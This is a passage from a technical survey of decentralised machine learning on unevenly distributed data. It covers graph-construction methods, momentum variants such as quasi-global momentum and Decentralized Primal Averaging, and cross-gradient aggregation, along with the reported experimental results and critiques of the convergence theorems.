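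In the convergence bound for non-convex losses, Le Bars and colleagues replace the ζ in the drift term ζ/(pε^(3/2)) with the square root of a bound on neighbourhood heterogeneity. The p in the denominator remains, so a sparse graph still amplifies the remaining imbalance. Their measure of neighbourhood heterogeneity also includes batch noise, which contributes a term that scales as σ/p, compared with σ/√p in the bounds of Koloskova and colleagues. Dandi, Koloskova and colleagues (2022), in *Data-heterogeneity-aware Mixing for Decentralized Learning*, keep noise separate and avoid this worse dependence on p.

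Random placement already reduces neighbourhood heterogeneity fairly well. If an agent averages equally over itself and k randomly chosen neighbours, the expected neighbourhood heterogeneity is roughly ζ²/(k + 1). With 100 agents, the exact figures are 24% of ζ² for three neighbours, 12% for seven and 6% for fourteen. Designing the graph can therefore help most when each agent has few neighbours.

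### Building the graph from label counts

*D-Cliques* (Bellet, Kermarrec and Lavoie, 2021) divides the agents into cliques, groups in which every agent is linked to every other, so that the pooled labels of each clique match the global mix. It measures a clique's skew by adding up, over all classes, the absolute difference between the class's share in the clique and its share overall. Its algorithm, Greedy Swap, starts from random cliques, then repeatedly picks two and swaps a pair of agents between them if that lowers their combined skew. With 100 agents, most holding two classes, and cliques of ten, the skew usually came close to zero within 400 steps.

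A few links between cliques let information spread through the network, but they upset the balance of classes in an agent's neighbourhood. If an agent whose clique already includes pictures of cats is linked to an outside agent that also has them, cats count twice. Bellet and colleagues therefore introduce Clique Averaging, in which agents average gradients only within their clique but average models with all their neighbours.

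On MNIST and CIFAR-10, 100 agents connected by D-Cliques learned almost as fast as on a complete graph, and on MNIST they learned far faster than on a ring. Bellet and colleagues show these comparisons only as accuracy curves. With 1,000 agents, each agent in D-Cliques has 18.9 links on average and sends 37.8 messages per round, because it sends gradients and models separately. Each agent would send 999 messages on a complete graph and two on a ring. For harder tasks, the cliques also have to be nearly complete. Removing 5 of the 45 links in each clique clearly slowed training on CIFAR-10.

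Le Bars and colleagues choose the links and the weights together. Their method, STL-FW, minimises the mismatch between neighbourhood and global label shares, plus a penalty that favours fast mixing:

1. Start with no links, so that each agent gives its own model a weight of 1.
2. Find the assignment of one sender to each agent that promises the largest improvement. This is a standard assignment problem, which a laptop solves in 0.3 seconds for 1,000 agents.
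3. Blend this assignment into the current weights in the best proportion.
4. Repeat until the agents have as many neighbours as the communication budget allows.

Each pass adds at most one incoming and one outgoing link per agent. In a simulation with ten equally common classes and one class per agent, nine neighbours were enough to remove the effect of differing data entirely.

Le Bars and colleagues also trained a linear model on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 100 agents, again reporting the results as curves. At equal budgets, STL-FW learned faster than random graphs and D-Cliques without Clique Averaging. With ten neighbours, it also beat an exponential graph with fourteen. On CIFAR-10, two neighbours per agent, as in a ring, were too few for good performance.

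For any number of agents, the mismatch after l passes is provably at most 16(λ + 1)/(l + 2), where λ is the strength of the mixing penalty. But the starting value is already at most λ + 1, so this bound is informative only when l exceeds 14. The experiments with ten or fewer neighbours are better evidence that the method works.

### Weights from gradient similarity

Dandi and colleagues keep the given links and change only the weights. Ideally, the weights would minimise the neighbourhood heterogeneity of the current gradients, but sending every gradient to every agent would require too much communication. Each agent therefore compresses its gradient to a short list of numbers by multiplying it by the same random matrix. This roughly preserves the inner products between gradients. The agents share these lists across the network and compute the best doubly stochastic weights from them.

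If each of 16 agents has a list of 1,000 numbers, the lists total 16,000 numbers, compared with roughly 270,000 weights in a ResNet-20. In the tests with momentum on CIFAR-10, the agents repeated the calculation only every 100 steps, so the extra traffic was small. Neighbouring agents still exchanged one model per link in each round.

The "fastest-mixing" weights maximise the mixing rate regardless of the data. Weights that balance the gradients may mix slowly, so the agents alternate between these and Metropolis–Hastings weights. The theorem by Dandi and colleagues does not cover this alternation. They trained ResNet-20 with EvoNorm on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1.

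| Graph | DSGD, Metropolis–Hastings | DSGD, gradient-based | With momentum, Metropolis–Hastings | With momentum, fastest-mixing | With momentum, gradient-based |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring, 16 agents | 74.71% | 78.21% | 77.52% | 79.06% | 80.75% |
| Torus, 16 agents | 76.13% | 79.08% | 80.45% | 80.28% | 82.22% |
| Social network, 32 agents | 77.68% | 79.54% | 80.71% | 80.91% | 83.24% |

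With the new weights, plain DSGD on the ring improved by 3.5 points and did better than it had on the torus with ordinary weights, which took twice as many messages. On the ring, the new weights beat the fastest-mixing weights by only 1.7 points, and standard deviations over the three runs were between 1.2 and 2.8 points. However, the gain is consistent across all three graphs, so chance is a less likely explanation.

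No choice of weights can help an agent whose neighbours all hold the same class as it does. In the ring with two blocks, this applies to half the agents.

### Exponential graphs

A graph can also mix so quickly that the placement of the data hardly matters. In the time-varying exponential graph, for example, each agent uses only one of its link distances (1, 2, 4 and so on) per exchange. If the number of agents is a power of two, one cycle through the distances gives every agent the exact average, so 16 agents need four exchanges.

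The agents need no information about each other's data, but they must share a numbering and be able to communicate with agents whose numbers are far from their own. Each agent sends one model per exchange. Differing data still cause some drift, because the agents take gradient steps before a cycle is complete.

Vogels, He and colleagues (2021), in *RelaySum for Decentralized Deep Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, tested the exponential scheme with 16 agents on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.01. They allowed two exchanges per gradient step, so that each agent sent as much as on a ring. With momentum, the scheme reached 88.5% accuracy. For a ring with quasi-global momentum, they report 63.3% in one table and 78.3% in another, so the scheme's advantage is uncertain but at least 10 points.

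### RelaySum

Gossip weakens an update at every hop, so distant agents receive it late and with little weight. RelaySum, the method that Vogels and colleagues propose, replaces gossip with sums that agents pass along a tree, a connected graph without loops. In each round, agent i does the following:

1. It takes a gradient step on its own data.
2. It sends each neighbour j the sum of its new model and the messages it received from all its *other* neighbours in the previous round. A counter records how many models the sum contains.
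3. It adds the messages it has just received to its own model and divides by the total number of models.

In a chain of three agents, for example, agent 1 receives the sum of agent 2's new model and agent 3's model from one round earlier. Agent 1 gives all three models a weight of ⅓. In general, after a start-up phase, every agent computes

x_i ← (1/n) Σ_j (agent j's model after its gradient step, d_ij rounds ago),

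where d_ij is zero for the agent's own model and otherwise one less than the number of hops between agents i and j.

The delays do not affect where training settles. Once the models stop changing, old and new copies are the same, so every agent computes the same average. All gradients are then evaluated at the same model and must sum to zero, which for convex losses happens only at the global minimum. Accordingly, the convergence bound for RelaySGD, the training algorithm based on RelaySum, contains no ζ. The bound grows with the length of the longest path in the tree, so delays can still slow training.

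The agents need no information about each other's data, and they can communicate over any spanning tree of an existing network. When any two agents can be linked, Vogels and colleagues use two binary trees, each carrying half of the parameters. An agent then sends two models' worth of data per round, as on a ring. Vogels and colleagues trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with 16 agents and no momentum.

| Method | α = 1 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
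| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact averaging | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| DSGD on a ring | 87.4% | 79.9% | 53.9% |
| RelaySGD on two binary trees | 87.4% | 86.9% | 84.6% |

With momentum, RelaySGD reached 89.2% at α = 0.01, only slightly more than the exponential scheme. The gap was larger for fine-tuning DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify news articles at α = 0.1. With the Adam optimiser, RelaySum reached 93.2%, the exponential scheme 88.3% and the ring 87.3%.

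A tree has only one path between any two agents, which could be a weakness in unreliable networks. When Vogels and colleagues dropped 10% of messages at random and let agents substitute their own models for missing ones, accuracy stayed at 89.3%. That test did not cover an agent in the middle leaving permanently, which would split the tree and force the remaining agents to build a new one.

### Random and adaptive neighbours

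In Epidemic Learning, a method from 2023, each agent sends its model to k randomly chosen agents in every round and averages the models it receives. The method needs no data about labels, but each agent must know how to reach all the others. More recent methods are designed to choose better partners than random selection does.

In Ioannou's (2025) bachelor's thesis, *Dynamic Topology Optimization for Non-IID Data in Decentralized Learning*, agents request models from peers whose models differ most from their own. On CIFAR-10, this method, DissDL, needed 1.34 times fewer rounds to match the best accuracy of its strongest competitor. Cox, Ioannou and Decouchant (2026) develop it into Morph in a paper with the same title. Every five rounds, each agent uses cosine similarity to compare its model, layer by layer, with those it has received. For agents it has not heard from directly, it estimates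 similarity from its neighbours' reports. It then favours dissimilar peers, adds a few random ones to keep the network connected, and keeps the number of incoming models fixed at k.

Cox and colleagues tested Morph on CIFAR-10 with 100 agents at α = 0.1. They did not include a ring.

| Neighbours k | Fixed random graph | Epidemic Learning | Morph | Complete graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
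| 3 | 61.6% | 60.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| 7 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 69.5% | 70.1% |
| 14 | 68.0% | 68.0% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

Morph's large lead with three neighbours disappears with seven, where a fixed random graph does just as well. This fits the estimate above that random neighbourhoods become more representative as they grow.

The comparison with Epidemic Learning is doubtful. Cox and colleagues say their version draws a random graph in which every agent has k neighbours, yet they report that at k = 3 an average of 14.1 of the 100 agents received no model in a round. In such a graph, every agent would receive a model. If each agent instead sent its model to three random peers, only about five agents would receive none. Their version may therefore have communicated less than intended.

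It is also unclear how much choosing dissimilar peers contributes to Morph's performance. In the Morph paper's own tests, the method learned faster with a weaker preference for such peers. Morph compares each candidate only with the agent's own model, so an agent may well pick several peers that all hold the same unfamiliar class.

*LFHE* (Liang, Gao and Long, 2026) restricts the search to neighbours of neighbours. Every five rounds, an agent picks one of these at random and decides whether to add a link to it or replace a current neighbour with it, using a score that mainly rewards links between agents whose classifier weights differ. Even in a network of 500, an agent has only about 10 to 12 candidates, whereas Morph's list of known peers grows to 499.

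In the main test, 30 agents trained on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, with one pass over the local data between exchanges. The ring reached 52.6% accuracy, a fixed random graph 67.4%, Epidemic Learning 70.0%, LFHE 71.6% and the complete graph 78.4%. An older implementation of DissDL reached 63.7%, less than the fixed random graph. Each agent had two neighbours in the ring and about four in the random graph, so some of the 15-point difference between them reflects extra communication. The network also contained batch normalisation, which may have made the sparse graphs look worse.

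Liang and colleagues' control experiments suggest that the score matters little for accuracy. Agents that chose randomly among neighbours of neighbours reached 74.62% accuracy, compared with 74.82% for LFHE in the same set of tests. In another test, Morph reached 72.25% and LFHE 71.37%, but both figures varied by about two points between runs. Allowing six neighbours instead of four raised LFHE's accuracy by 1.6 points, but increased transmissions by 39% in the run where Liang and colleagues counted them.

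### Private labels, fixed links and other kinds of skew

D-Cliques and STL-FW need the label proportions of every agent. A hospital may not want to reveal how many of its patients have a certain disease, even if it never shares an image. Bellet and colleagues suggest obtaining the proportions by decentralised averaging. This yields only the global proportions, but Greedy Swap also needs each agent's own. Gradient lists and model similarities avoid explicit counts but probably still reveal which agents hold similar data.

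Geography may also determine which nodes can communicate. A sensor with a short-range radio cannot join a clique on the other side of a city, and exponential graphs, Epidemic Learning and Morph have the same problem. LFHE also needs new links, though only to neighbours of neighbours. Gradient-based weights and RelaySum on a spanning tree use only existing links.

A graph built from labels may not help if the data differ in other ways. Greedy Swap cannot distinguish two hospitals that have the same proportion of pneumonia cases but use different scanners. Le Bars and colleagues' label-based bound assumes that images of a given class have the same distribution everywhere, which is false in this example. Bellet and colleagues propose estimating the distribution of each agent's images and building cliques from those estimates, but they have not tested this. Gradient-based weights can respond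 to such differences because the gradients reflect them, and RelaySum requires no information about how the data differ.

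## Momentum built from local gradients and from averaged models

Agents that cannot change their graph or its weights can still change the direction in which they step. Most training of image-recognition networks uses momentum, which means stepping along a decaying sum of past gradients instead of the latest gradient alone. In the simplest decentralised version, agent i keeps a buffer m_i, a list of numbers as long as the model, and in each round updates it to

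m_i ← βm_i + g_i.

Each node i steps to x_i − ηm_i, where m_i is its momentum buffer, and then averages with its neighbours as in DSGD. The momentum factor β is usually 0.9. If the gradient stays at g, the buffer grows towards g/(1 − β), which is 10g for β = 0.9. Gradients that keep changing sign largely cancel. On a single machine, this speeds up training in directions where the loss falls steadily.

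Skewed data biases an agent's gradients in a consistent direction. An agent without pictures of trucks, for example, lowers its score for trucks step after step, and its momentum buffer accumulates these gradients. Averaging the models leaves the buffers unchanged, so after each exchange the agent moves in the same biased direction again.

### What a private buffer does to drift

In the example of two agents with minima at 0 and 4, each momentum buffer holds g_i/(1 − β) once the models stop moving, so the agents settle where plain DSGD would with a step size of η/(1 − β). With η = 0.1, β = 0.9 and the same weak mixing as before, they end at 0.43 and 3.86, compared with 1.875 and 3.375 without momentum. Their mean falls from 2.625 to 2.14, further from the global minimum at 3.

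*DecentLaM* (2021) proves that local momentum can greatly amplify the bias that heterogeneous data causes in decentralised SGD (DSGD), especially as the momentum coefficient β approaches 1. To counter this, it treats DSGD as ordinary gradient descent on a modified loss and applies momentum to that loss. The method is meant for large batches, where there is too little gradient noise to mask the bias.

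Agents can also undo the amplification with a step size ten times smaller, but this loses much of the speed that momentum offers. Smaller steps may explain why private buffers do less damage in practice than in the example. Lin and colleagues tuned the learning rate for every method. On their ring of 16 at α = 0.1, local momentum helped by about three points with EvoNorm and made no clear difference with group normalisation.

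### Two minima in a plane

Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with two agents that start at (0, 0) in a plane and have their minima at (0, 5) and (4, 0). Each agent's gradient points at its own minimum and has constant length. After every step, the agents average their positions exactly. With momentum (β = 0.9), the agents get closer to the global minimum than they do without it, but they oscillate around that minimum. Lin and colleagues attribute the oscillation to biased gradients that have built up in the local buffers.

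A single shared buffer would produce the same path, so this example cannot show that private buffers cause the swinging. Both agents compute their gradients at the same averaged position, and the next averaged position depends only on the mean of the two buffers. The swinging occurs because the buffers still contain earlier gradients when the current ones cancel, which carries the position past the minimum. Private buffers make a difference only when averaging is imperfect, as in the example with minima at 0 and 4.

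### Sharing the buffers

The obvious remedy is to average the momentum buffers as well as the models. Agents can do this with their neighbours, which doubles the traffic, or across the whole network. *SlowMo* (2019) proposes averaging less often. Workers take many steps with any standard method, then average their models exactly and apply momentum to the change since the last exact average. The steps between these averages do not use this slow momentum buffer. The method improved accuracy in image classification and machine translation and has a convergence guarantee for non-convex losses, but it was designed for data centres, where all workers can have similar data.

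Lin and colleagues compared these options on the ring of 16, training ResNet-20 with EvoNorm on CIFAR-10. All the momentum methods in the table use Nesterov momentum, a common variant of the update above. The simpler update gave nearly the same accuracy at α = 0.1 for both local and quasi-global momentum.

| Momentum | Exchanged in addition to models on the ring | α = 1 | α = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
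| None | Nothing | 88.88% | 74.55% |
| Local | Nothing | 89.98% | 77.48% |
| Local | Gradients, with neighbours | 90.10% | 78.58% |
| Local | Buffers, with neighbours | 90.48% | 79.83% |
| Local | Buffers, across the network | 90.96% | 81.22% |
| SlowMo | Models, across the network at intervals | 91.06% | 79.20% |
| Quasi-global | Nothing | 91.28% | 82.20% |

At α = 0.1, sharing momentum buffers across the network gains 3.7 points over keeping them private, and sharing them only with neighbours gains 2.4. The spread between runs was 1.2 to 4.1 points, so the exact order is uncertain. Network-wide sharing also has little practical use, because agents that can average their buffers exactly after every step can instead average their models exactly, which removes the drift altogether.

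In the same experiments, local momentum reached only 71.24% on a complete graph at α = 0.1, less than on the ring. This is puzzling because, by the argument about the plane, exact averaging after every step should make private buffers equivalent to one shared buffer and bring the result close to the 92.18% of centralised training. The implementation probably differs in some detail from the algorithm as written, such as when the agents average or which models the researchers tested.

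### Quasi-global momentum

Quasi-global momentum, the method in the last row of the table, needs no extra messages. Lin and colleagues call the algorithm QG-DSGDm. In each round, agent i does the following:

1. It computes a gradient g_i on a batch of its own data, at its current model x_i.
2. It adds β times its buffer to get the direction βm_i + g_i.
3. It steps to x_i − η(βm_i + g_i).
4. It averages the result with its neighbours' results, which gives its next model x_i⁺.
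5. It computes d_i = (x_i − x_i⁺)/η, the change in its model over the round, scaled by the step size.
6. It updates the buffer to μm_i + (1 − μ)d_i.

Here μ sets how slowly the buffer changes and is unrelated to curvature. Lin and colleagues always set μ = β, so the method adds no setting to tune. It differs from local momentum only in updating the buffer with the model's change, measured after averaging, instead of the agent's own gradient.

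Writing out the averaging step shows why this change contains information about the neighbours:

d_i = Σ_j w_ij (βm_j + g_j) + (x_i − Σ_j w_ij x_j)/η.

The first sum is the average direction in which the agent and its neighbours have just moved. The model each neighbour sends already includes its gradient, so the agent obtains this average by subtraction. The remaining part measures how far the agent's old model was from the average of the old models around it. Because the sum also includes the neighbours' buffers, information from more distant agents reaches the agent over later rounds.

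Suppose the two agents with minima at 0 and 4 both start at the global minimum and now give each model weight ½. Their gradients are 3 and −3, and averaging returns both models to 3, where they started, so both quasi-global buffers stay at zero. With local momentum, the buffers would grow towards 30 and −30, and in every round each agent would step three units away from the minimum and averaging would bring it back.

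With the weak mixing of the earlier example, the quasi-global buffers also fall to zero once the models stop moving. The agents then settle at 1.875 and 3.375, the same values as under plain DSGD. But if all agents have the same steady gradient g, their steps grow to ten times the normal size. The method thus speeds up shared movement without amplifying the agents' lasting disagreement, but it does not remove the drift of plain DSGD.

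Lin and colleagues offer faster agreement between agents as another explanation for the gain. They removed the gradients, leaving only averaging and the buffer, and found that agents on a ring reached approximate agreement faster than with plain gossip. This effect depends strongly on ring size. With equal weights and β = μ = 0.9, the slowest pattern of disagreement among 64 agents eventually shrinks by 0.66% per round, compared with 0.32% for plain gossip. Among 16 agents, it shrinks faster than with plain gossip at first, but eventually by only 3.1% per round, compared with 5.1%. Faster agreement is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the gain on the ring of 16.

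Some of the gain could be unrelated to differences in data. On a single machine, QG-DSGDm reduces to quasi-hyperbolic momentum, a variant that Lin and colleagues found to be better than ordinary momentum there too. This probably explains little of the improvement under strong skew, because on the ring of 16, quasi-global momentum added only 0.4 points at α = 10, compared with 4.7 at α = 0.1.

### How much of the loss it recovers

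The next table compares local and quasi-global momentum at α = 0.1 with 16 agents. The last column gives the share of the gap between local momentum and centralised training that quasi-global momentum closes.

| Task and network | Graph | Centralised | Local | Quasi-global | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 with group normalisation | Ring | 88.06% | 71.86% | 82.78% | 67% |
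| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | Ring | 88.87% | 77.45% | 83.41% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 with EvoNorm | Ring | 92.18% | 77.48% | 82.20% | 32% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 with EvoNorm | Time-varying exponential | 69.55% | 58.52% | 61.44% | 26% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 with EvoNorm | Ring | 69.55% | 53.15% | 56.50% | 20% |
| ImageNet-32, wider ResNet-20 with EvoNorm | Ring | 44.43% | 16.71% | 19.53% | 10% |

Quasi-global momentum helps in every row, but on the harder tasks most of the accuracy loss remains. On ImageNet-32, it recovers 2.8 of the 27.7 points. On full ImageNet, the graph matters more than the type of momentum: local momentum on the exponential graph beats quasi-global momentum on the ring by two points, although each agent on the exponential graph sends one model per round instead of two. Lin and colleagues used a single learning rate for all the full ImageNet runs because tuning would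 have taken too much computation, so better tuning might change those gaps.

Lin and colleagues tried several values of β for local momentum, but none overcame the difficulty with skewed data. They also found that updating the quasi-global buffer in every round worked better than updating it once every few rounds.

### What the convergence theorem covers

For non-convex losses, Lin and colleagues prove that the squared global gradient of the merged model, averaged over training, falls to ε within a number of steps proportional to

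Lσ²/(nε²) + Lζ̃/(pε^(3/2)) + (L/ε)(1/p + 1/((1 − μ)(1 − β)²)).

The noise term does not grow with β, whereas in earlier analyses of distributed momentum it had a factor of 1/(1 − β). The drift term depends on p and ε as it does in the bound for plain DSGD, but with ζ̃² in place of ζ². Here ζ̃² is ζ² plus a multiple of the noise σ², which is 2σ² when μ = β. The theorem therefore shows that this kind of momentum does not make the drift term much worse, but gives no reason to expect it to be better than plain DSGD.

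It also requires β/(1 − β) ≤ p/21. On a ring of 16, this limits β to about 0.005. Even on a complete graph, where p = 1, the limit is about 0.045, so the usual value of 0.9 violates the condition on every graph. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the method performs well outside this range, where the only evidence is experimental.

### When only some clients take part

*On the Limits of Momentum in Decentralized and Federated Optimization* (Zaccone, Karimireddy and Masone, 2025) gives a stronger negative result for a different setting, one with a server and only some clients taking part in each round. It analyses FedAvgM, where the server applies momentum to the clients' updates, and FedCM, where the clients use the server's momentum in their local steps.

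Their proof needs only two clients, with losses ½x² + Gx and ½x² − Gx when the curvature is 1. The minima are at −G and G, and the global minimum is at 0. The clients take turns, one per round, and compute exact gradients. This should be an easy case for momentum, because the server sees both losses every two rounds. Yet with a constant step size, the model ends up jumping between two points at a distance of

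η(1 − β)G / (2(1 + β) − η(1 − β))

on either side of the minimum. At η = 0.1 and G = 1, the distance is 0.053 without momentum and 0.0026 with β = 0.9. Momentum makes the error about 20 times smaller here, but the error remains proportional to G.

Zaccone and colleagues then choose the step size to suit a run of T rounds and show that, for any β, the final loss exceeds its minimum by an amount that scales as G²/T². Shrinking the step size during training does not remove the dependence on G either. If the step size falls faster than 1/t, the total distance the model can travel is limited, and it may never reach the optimum. Taking more local steps increases the effect of G, more so for FedCM than for FedAvgM.

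If both clients took part in every round, the terms Gx and −Gx would cancel and G would disappear. Zaccone and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, with full participation, momentum converges however much the data differ. The only method they name that avoids the limit with clients in rotation is their own Generalized Heavy-Ball Momentum, which approximates the momentum that full participation would give.

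In one CIFAR-10 test, FedCM gave no substantial improvement over FedAvg with either a ResNet-20 or a smaller network. The test used 100 clients with extremely skewed labels, and ten of them took part in each round in a fixed rotation.

Despite the word "decentralized" in the title, the theorems do not cover gossip on a graph, where every agent takes a step in every round but receives models only from its neighbours. Quasi-global momentum had a similar limit in that setting, as it did not remove DSGD's bias in the example with minima at 0 and 4.

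### Decentralized Primal Averaging

Ghaderyan and Werner reduce the bias further by changing where each agent computes its gradient. Their method, Decentralized Primal Averaging (DPA), combines quasi-global momentum with primal averaging, a technique from centralised training in which the final model is a running average of the models the optimiser produces.

Each agent keeps two models: y_i, which takes the gradient steps, and x_i, the slowly changing output model. A third sequence, z_i, is the point at which the agent computes its gradient. One round works as follows:

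1. The agent sets z_i = by_i + (1 − b)x_i and computes the gradient g_i there.
2. It steps from y_i to y_i − η(β₁m_i + g_i) and averages the result with its neighbours' results to get the new y_i.
3. It updates its buffer to (1 − β₂)m_i + β₂d_i, where d_i is the change in y_i divided by −η, as in quasi-global momentum.
4. It moves its output model a little towards the new y_i, to (1 − a)x_i + ay_i, and averages this with its neighbours in a second exchange.

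During training, Ghaderyan and Werner lower b from 0.3 to 0.1 and a from 0.005 to 0.0001, so the gradient point lies mostly at the output model.

Without the second exchange, each output model would be a running average of that agent's own y_i, which would remove random noise but not a bias in a consistent direction. With the exchange, each round adds only a tiny fraction of the disagreement between the y_i, while gossip keeps reducing the disagreement already present between the output models. On a ring of 16 agents with equal weights, the pattern of disagreement that gossip removes most slowly settles at 9% of its size in the y_i for a = 0.005, and at 0.2% for a = 0.0001.

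With η = 0.1 and the final values of a and b, the output models of the two agents with minima at 0 and 4 both end at about 2.94, within 0.001 of each other. Under plain DSGD, they end at 1.875 and 3.375. The y_i remain far apart, at about 1.81 and 4.08, but the gradient points are only 0.23 apart. As a result, the merged model has the same bias as under DSGD with a step size ten times smaller.

This advantage at equal step sizes does not carry over directly to neural networks. For most of their networks, Ghaderyan and Werner use a learning rate of 5.0 for DPA and at most 0.1 for the older methods, and a larger learning rate increases drift. DPA also sends twice as much data per round as DSGD.

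In a variant called DPA-1G, agents send each neighbour only one model per round. For four rounds, they update y_i with an exchange and x_i without one. In the fifth, they compute no gradient, leave y_i and the buffer unchanged, and use the exchange to average the output models. They therefore compute a fifth fewer gradients over the same number of rounds. On the 16-agent ring at α = 0.01, both versions were clearly more accurate than quasi-global momentum alone.

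Ghaderyan and Werner also tested DPA without momentum on CIFAR-10 in that setting, though they report the comparison only as curves. Accuracy was lower both early in training and at the end, so the momentum buffer improves accuracy beyond what primal averaging achieves alone. Without momentum, training was unstable when they held b fixed at 0.2.

### What the theory of DPA requires

For non-convex losses, Ghaderyan and Werner bound the squared global gradient at the merged output model, averaged over T rounds. If the step size is proportional to √(n/T), the bound is proportional to

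D₁/√(nT) + D₂n/T.

The data differences affect the bound only through D₂, which grows with ζ² and σ² and depends on the graph. Once T exceeds (D₂/D₁)²n³, the first term dominates and adding agents speeds up training, provided D₁ does not grow with n. A related bound covers the agents' own output models, averaged over all agents and rounds, but not the last model of a run.

The theorem's conditions are as far from practice as those for QG-DSGDm. With β₂ = 0.8 on a ring of 16, β₁ can be at most about 0.003, while the experiments on rings use 0.90 and 0.95. Ghaderyan and Werner describe this limit as a requirement of the proof, not a guide to tuning.

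The noise part of D₁ also contains 9/(4a²), where a is the smallest averaging coefficient used in training. At a = 0.0001, this term is 225 million, so very slow averaging, which helps in the two-agent example, makes the guarantee almost uninformative. The theorem shows that DPA converges under suitable settings, but it gives no useful bound on its speed under the settings in the experiments, and it does not cover DPA-1G.

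### Adam-type optimisers

Language models are usually trained with Adam, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so large gradients do not automatically lead to large steps.

If each agent runs Adam on its own gradients, differences in data can cause drift even when averaging is exact. Suppose three agents have steady gradients of 4, −2 and −2 for some parameter. The gradients cancel, so DSGD with exact averaging leaves the averaged model unchanged. Adam turns them into steps of equal size, one in one direction and two in the other, so the averaged model moves away from the optimum.

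Sharing the squared averages would fix this example, because all three agents would divide by the same number. *Compressed Decentralized Momentum Stochastic Gradient Methods for Nonconvex Optimization* (2025) describes an earlier framework in which agents send these averages along with the model in every round, which doubles the traffic.

Lin and colleagues extend quasi-global momentum to Adam. In their QG-DAdam, each agent computes the change in its averaged model, scales it to length 1, and uses it to update both of Adam's running averages. The agent's own gradient affects only the current step. At α = 0.1, QG-DAdam raised accuracy from 87.29% to 88.33% when DistilBERT was fine-tuned to classify news articles. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 65.52% to 66.86%, a gain smaller than the spread between runs. Quasi-global momentum without Adam reached 82.20%. Lin and colleagues give no convergence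 proof for QG-DAdam.

*DECA* adapts the idea to full fine-tuning of large language models. To save memory and communication, the agents divide the model into blocks and train one block at a time. They reset both running averages to zero at the start of each block's turn because the old values would be out of date. While training a block, they add the scaled change in the averaged model to both running averages, as in QG-DAdam. Unlike in QG-DAdam, each agent's own gradients also stay in the running averages, so some of the agent's bias can build up over the steps spent on that block.

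*DECA* includes a convergence theorem showing that, with the number of blocks fixed, the average squared gradient falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps. But the proof assumes that all gradients stay below a fixed bound and that moving from one block to the next cannot raise the loss too much.

*Compressed Decentralized Momentum Stochastic Gradient Methods for Nonconvex Optimization* argues that earlier adaptive methods that assume bounded gradients cannot handle heterogeneous data. This claim is too strong, because a method can work where its proof does not apply. The weakness of such a bound, as Koloskova and colleagues pointed out for DSGD, is that it cannot distinguish similar data from different data. The theorem for DECA therefore cannot show whether the shared information reduces drift.

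## Gradients computed on neighbours' data

Quasi-global momentum gives an agent only indirect information about its neighbours' data, through changes in the averaged models. An agent can get this information directly by sending its model to a neighbour, which computes the gradient on its own data and returns it. Write g_ij for the gradient of agent i's model on agent j's data:

g_ij = ∇f_j(x_i).

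If i and j are the same agent, this is the self-gradient, the only gradient that DSGD uses. Otherwise it is a cross-gradient. In practice, each agent estimates these gradients on a random batch.

Esfandiari, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Gradient Aggregation for Decentralized Learning from Non-IID Data*, build an algorithm, CGA, on this exchange. In each round, agent i does the following:

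1. It computes its self-gradient g_ii.
2. It sends its model to every neighbour and receives their models.
3. It computes the gradient of each neighbour's model on its own data and sends it back. In return, it receives a cross-gradient g_ij from each neighbour j.
4. It combines its self-gradient and the cross-gradients into a single direction z.
5. It averages its model with its neighbours' models and adds a momentum step against z.

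### A direction that conflicts with no neighbour

In step 4, CGA looks for the direction closest to the self-gradient that conflicts with none of the cross-gradients. A direction z conflicts with a cross-gradient if their inner product is negative, because a small step against z would then raise that neighbour's loss. This gives a quadratic programme:

minimise ½‖z − g_ii‖² subject to Gz ≥ 0,

where each row of G is one neighbour's cross-gradient.

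CGA's programme comes from continual learning, where a network learns several tasks in turn and tends to forget the earlier ones. The method in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) stores some examples from each old task. If a new gradient would raise the loss on them, the method replaces it with the closest gradient that would not. In CGA, the neighbours' data take the place of the old tasks.

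The unknown z has as many entries as the model has parameters. Esfandiari and colleagues therefore solve the dual problem, which has only one unknown per neighbour:

minimise ½uᵀGGᵀu + g_iiᵀGᵀu subject to u ≥ 0.

The solution then gives z = g_ii + Gᵀu, so the agent adds just enough of each cross-gradient to remove the conflicts.

Suppose an agent has the self-gradient (1, 0) and its only neighbour returns the cross-gradient (−1, 1). Their inner product is −1, so a step of size η against the self-gradient would lower the agent's own loss by about η and raise the neighbour's by the same amount. The dual problem is to minimise u² − u, which gives u = ½ and z = (½, ½). The same step against z lowers the agent's own loss by about η/2 and leaves the neighbour's unchanged. The plain average of the two gradients is (0, ½), and a step against it lowers the neighbour's loss by about η/2 but leaves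 the agent's own unchanged.

The average and the projection both lower the mean of the two losses by about η/4, but the average takes a shorter step. The projection therefore favours the agent's own data without reducing the mean loss any faster.

The projection can also stop too early. In the earlier example of two agents with minima at 0 and 4, the gradients have opposite signs everywhere between the minima, so the only update that conflicts with neither is zero. With exact gradients, two agents that both start at 1 would stay there, although the global minimum is at 3. Batch noise would move them, and a network that can fit every agent's data has less of this problem because all the gradients can vanish together. Still, the projection can stop at any point where no step helps one agent without hurting another, and there can be many such points.

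The convergence theorem for CGA does not rule this out. For non-convex losses, it bounds the average squared global gradient after K rounds by a multiple of 1/√(nK), plus terms that shrink faster. But the theorem assumes that the distance between the projected direction and the self-gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. For two agents stuck at 1, agent 1's self-gradient is 1 and its projected direction is 0, so this distance stays at 1 however long they train.

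### Tests with the classes split between agents

Esfandiari and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 by class. Each agent held two classes when there were 5 agents, and one class when there were 10 or 40. The agents trained a small convolutional network on a complete graph, a ring or a bipartite graph. The comparison included DSGD with momentum; SGP, a variant of DSGD that also works on directed graphs; and SwarmSGD, in which random pairs of agents average their models. The last row is CompCGA, a compressed version of CGA.

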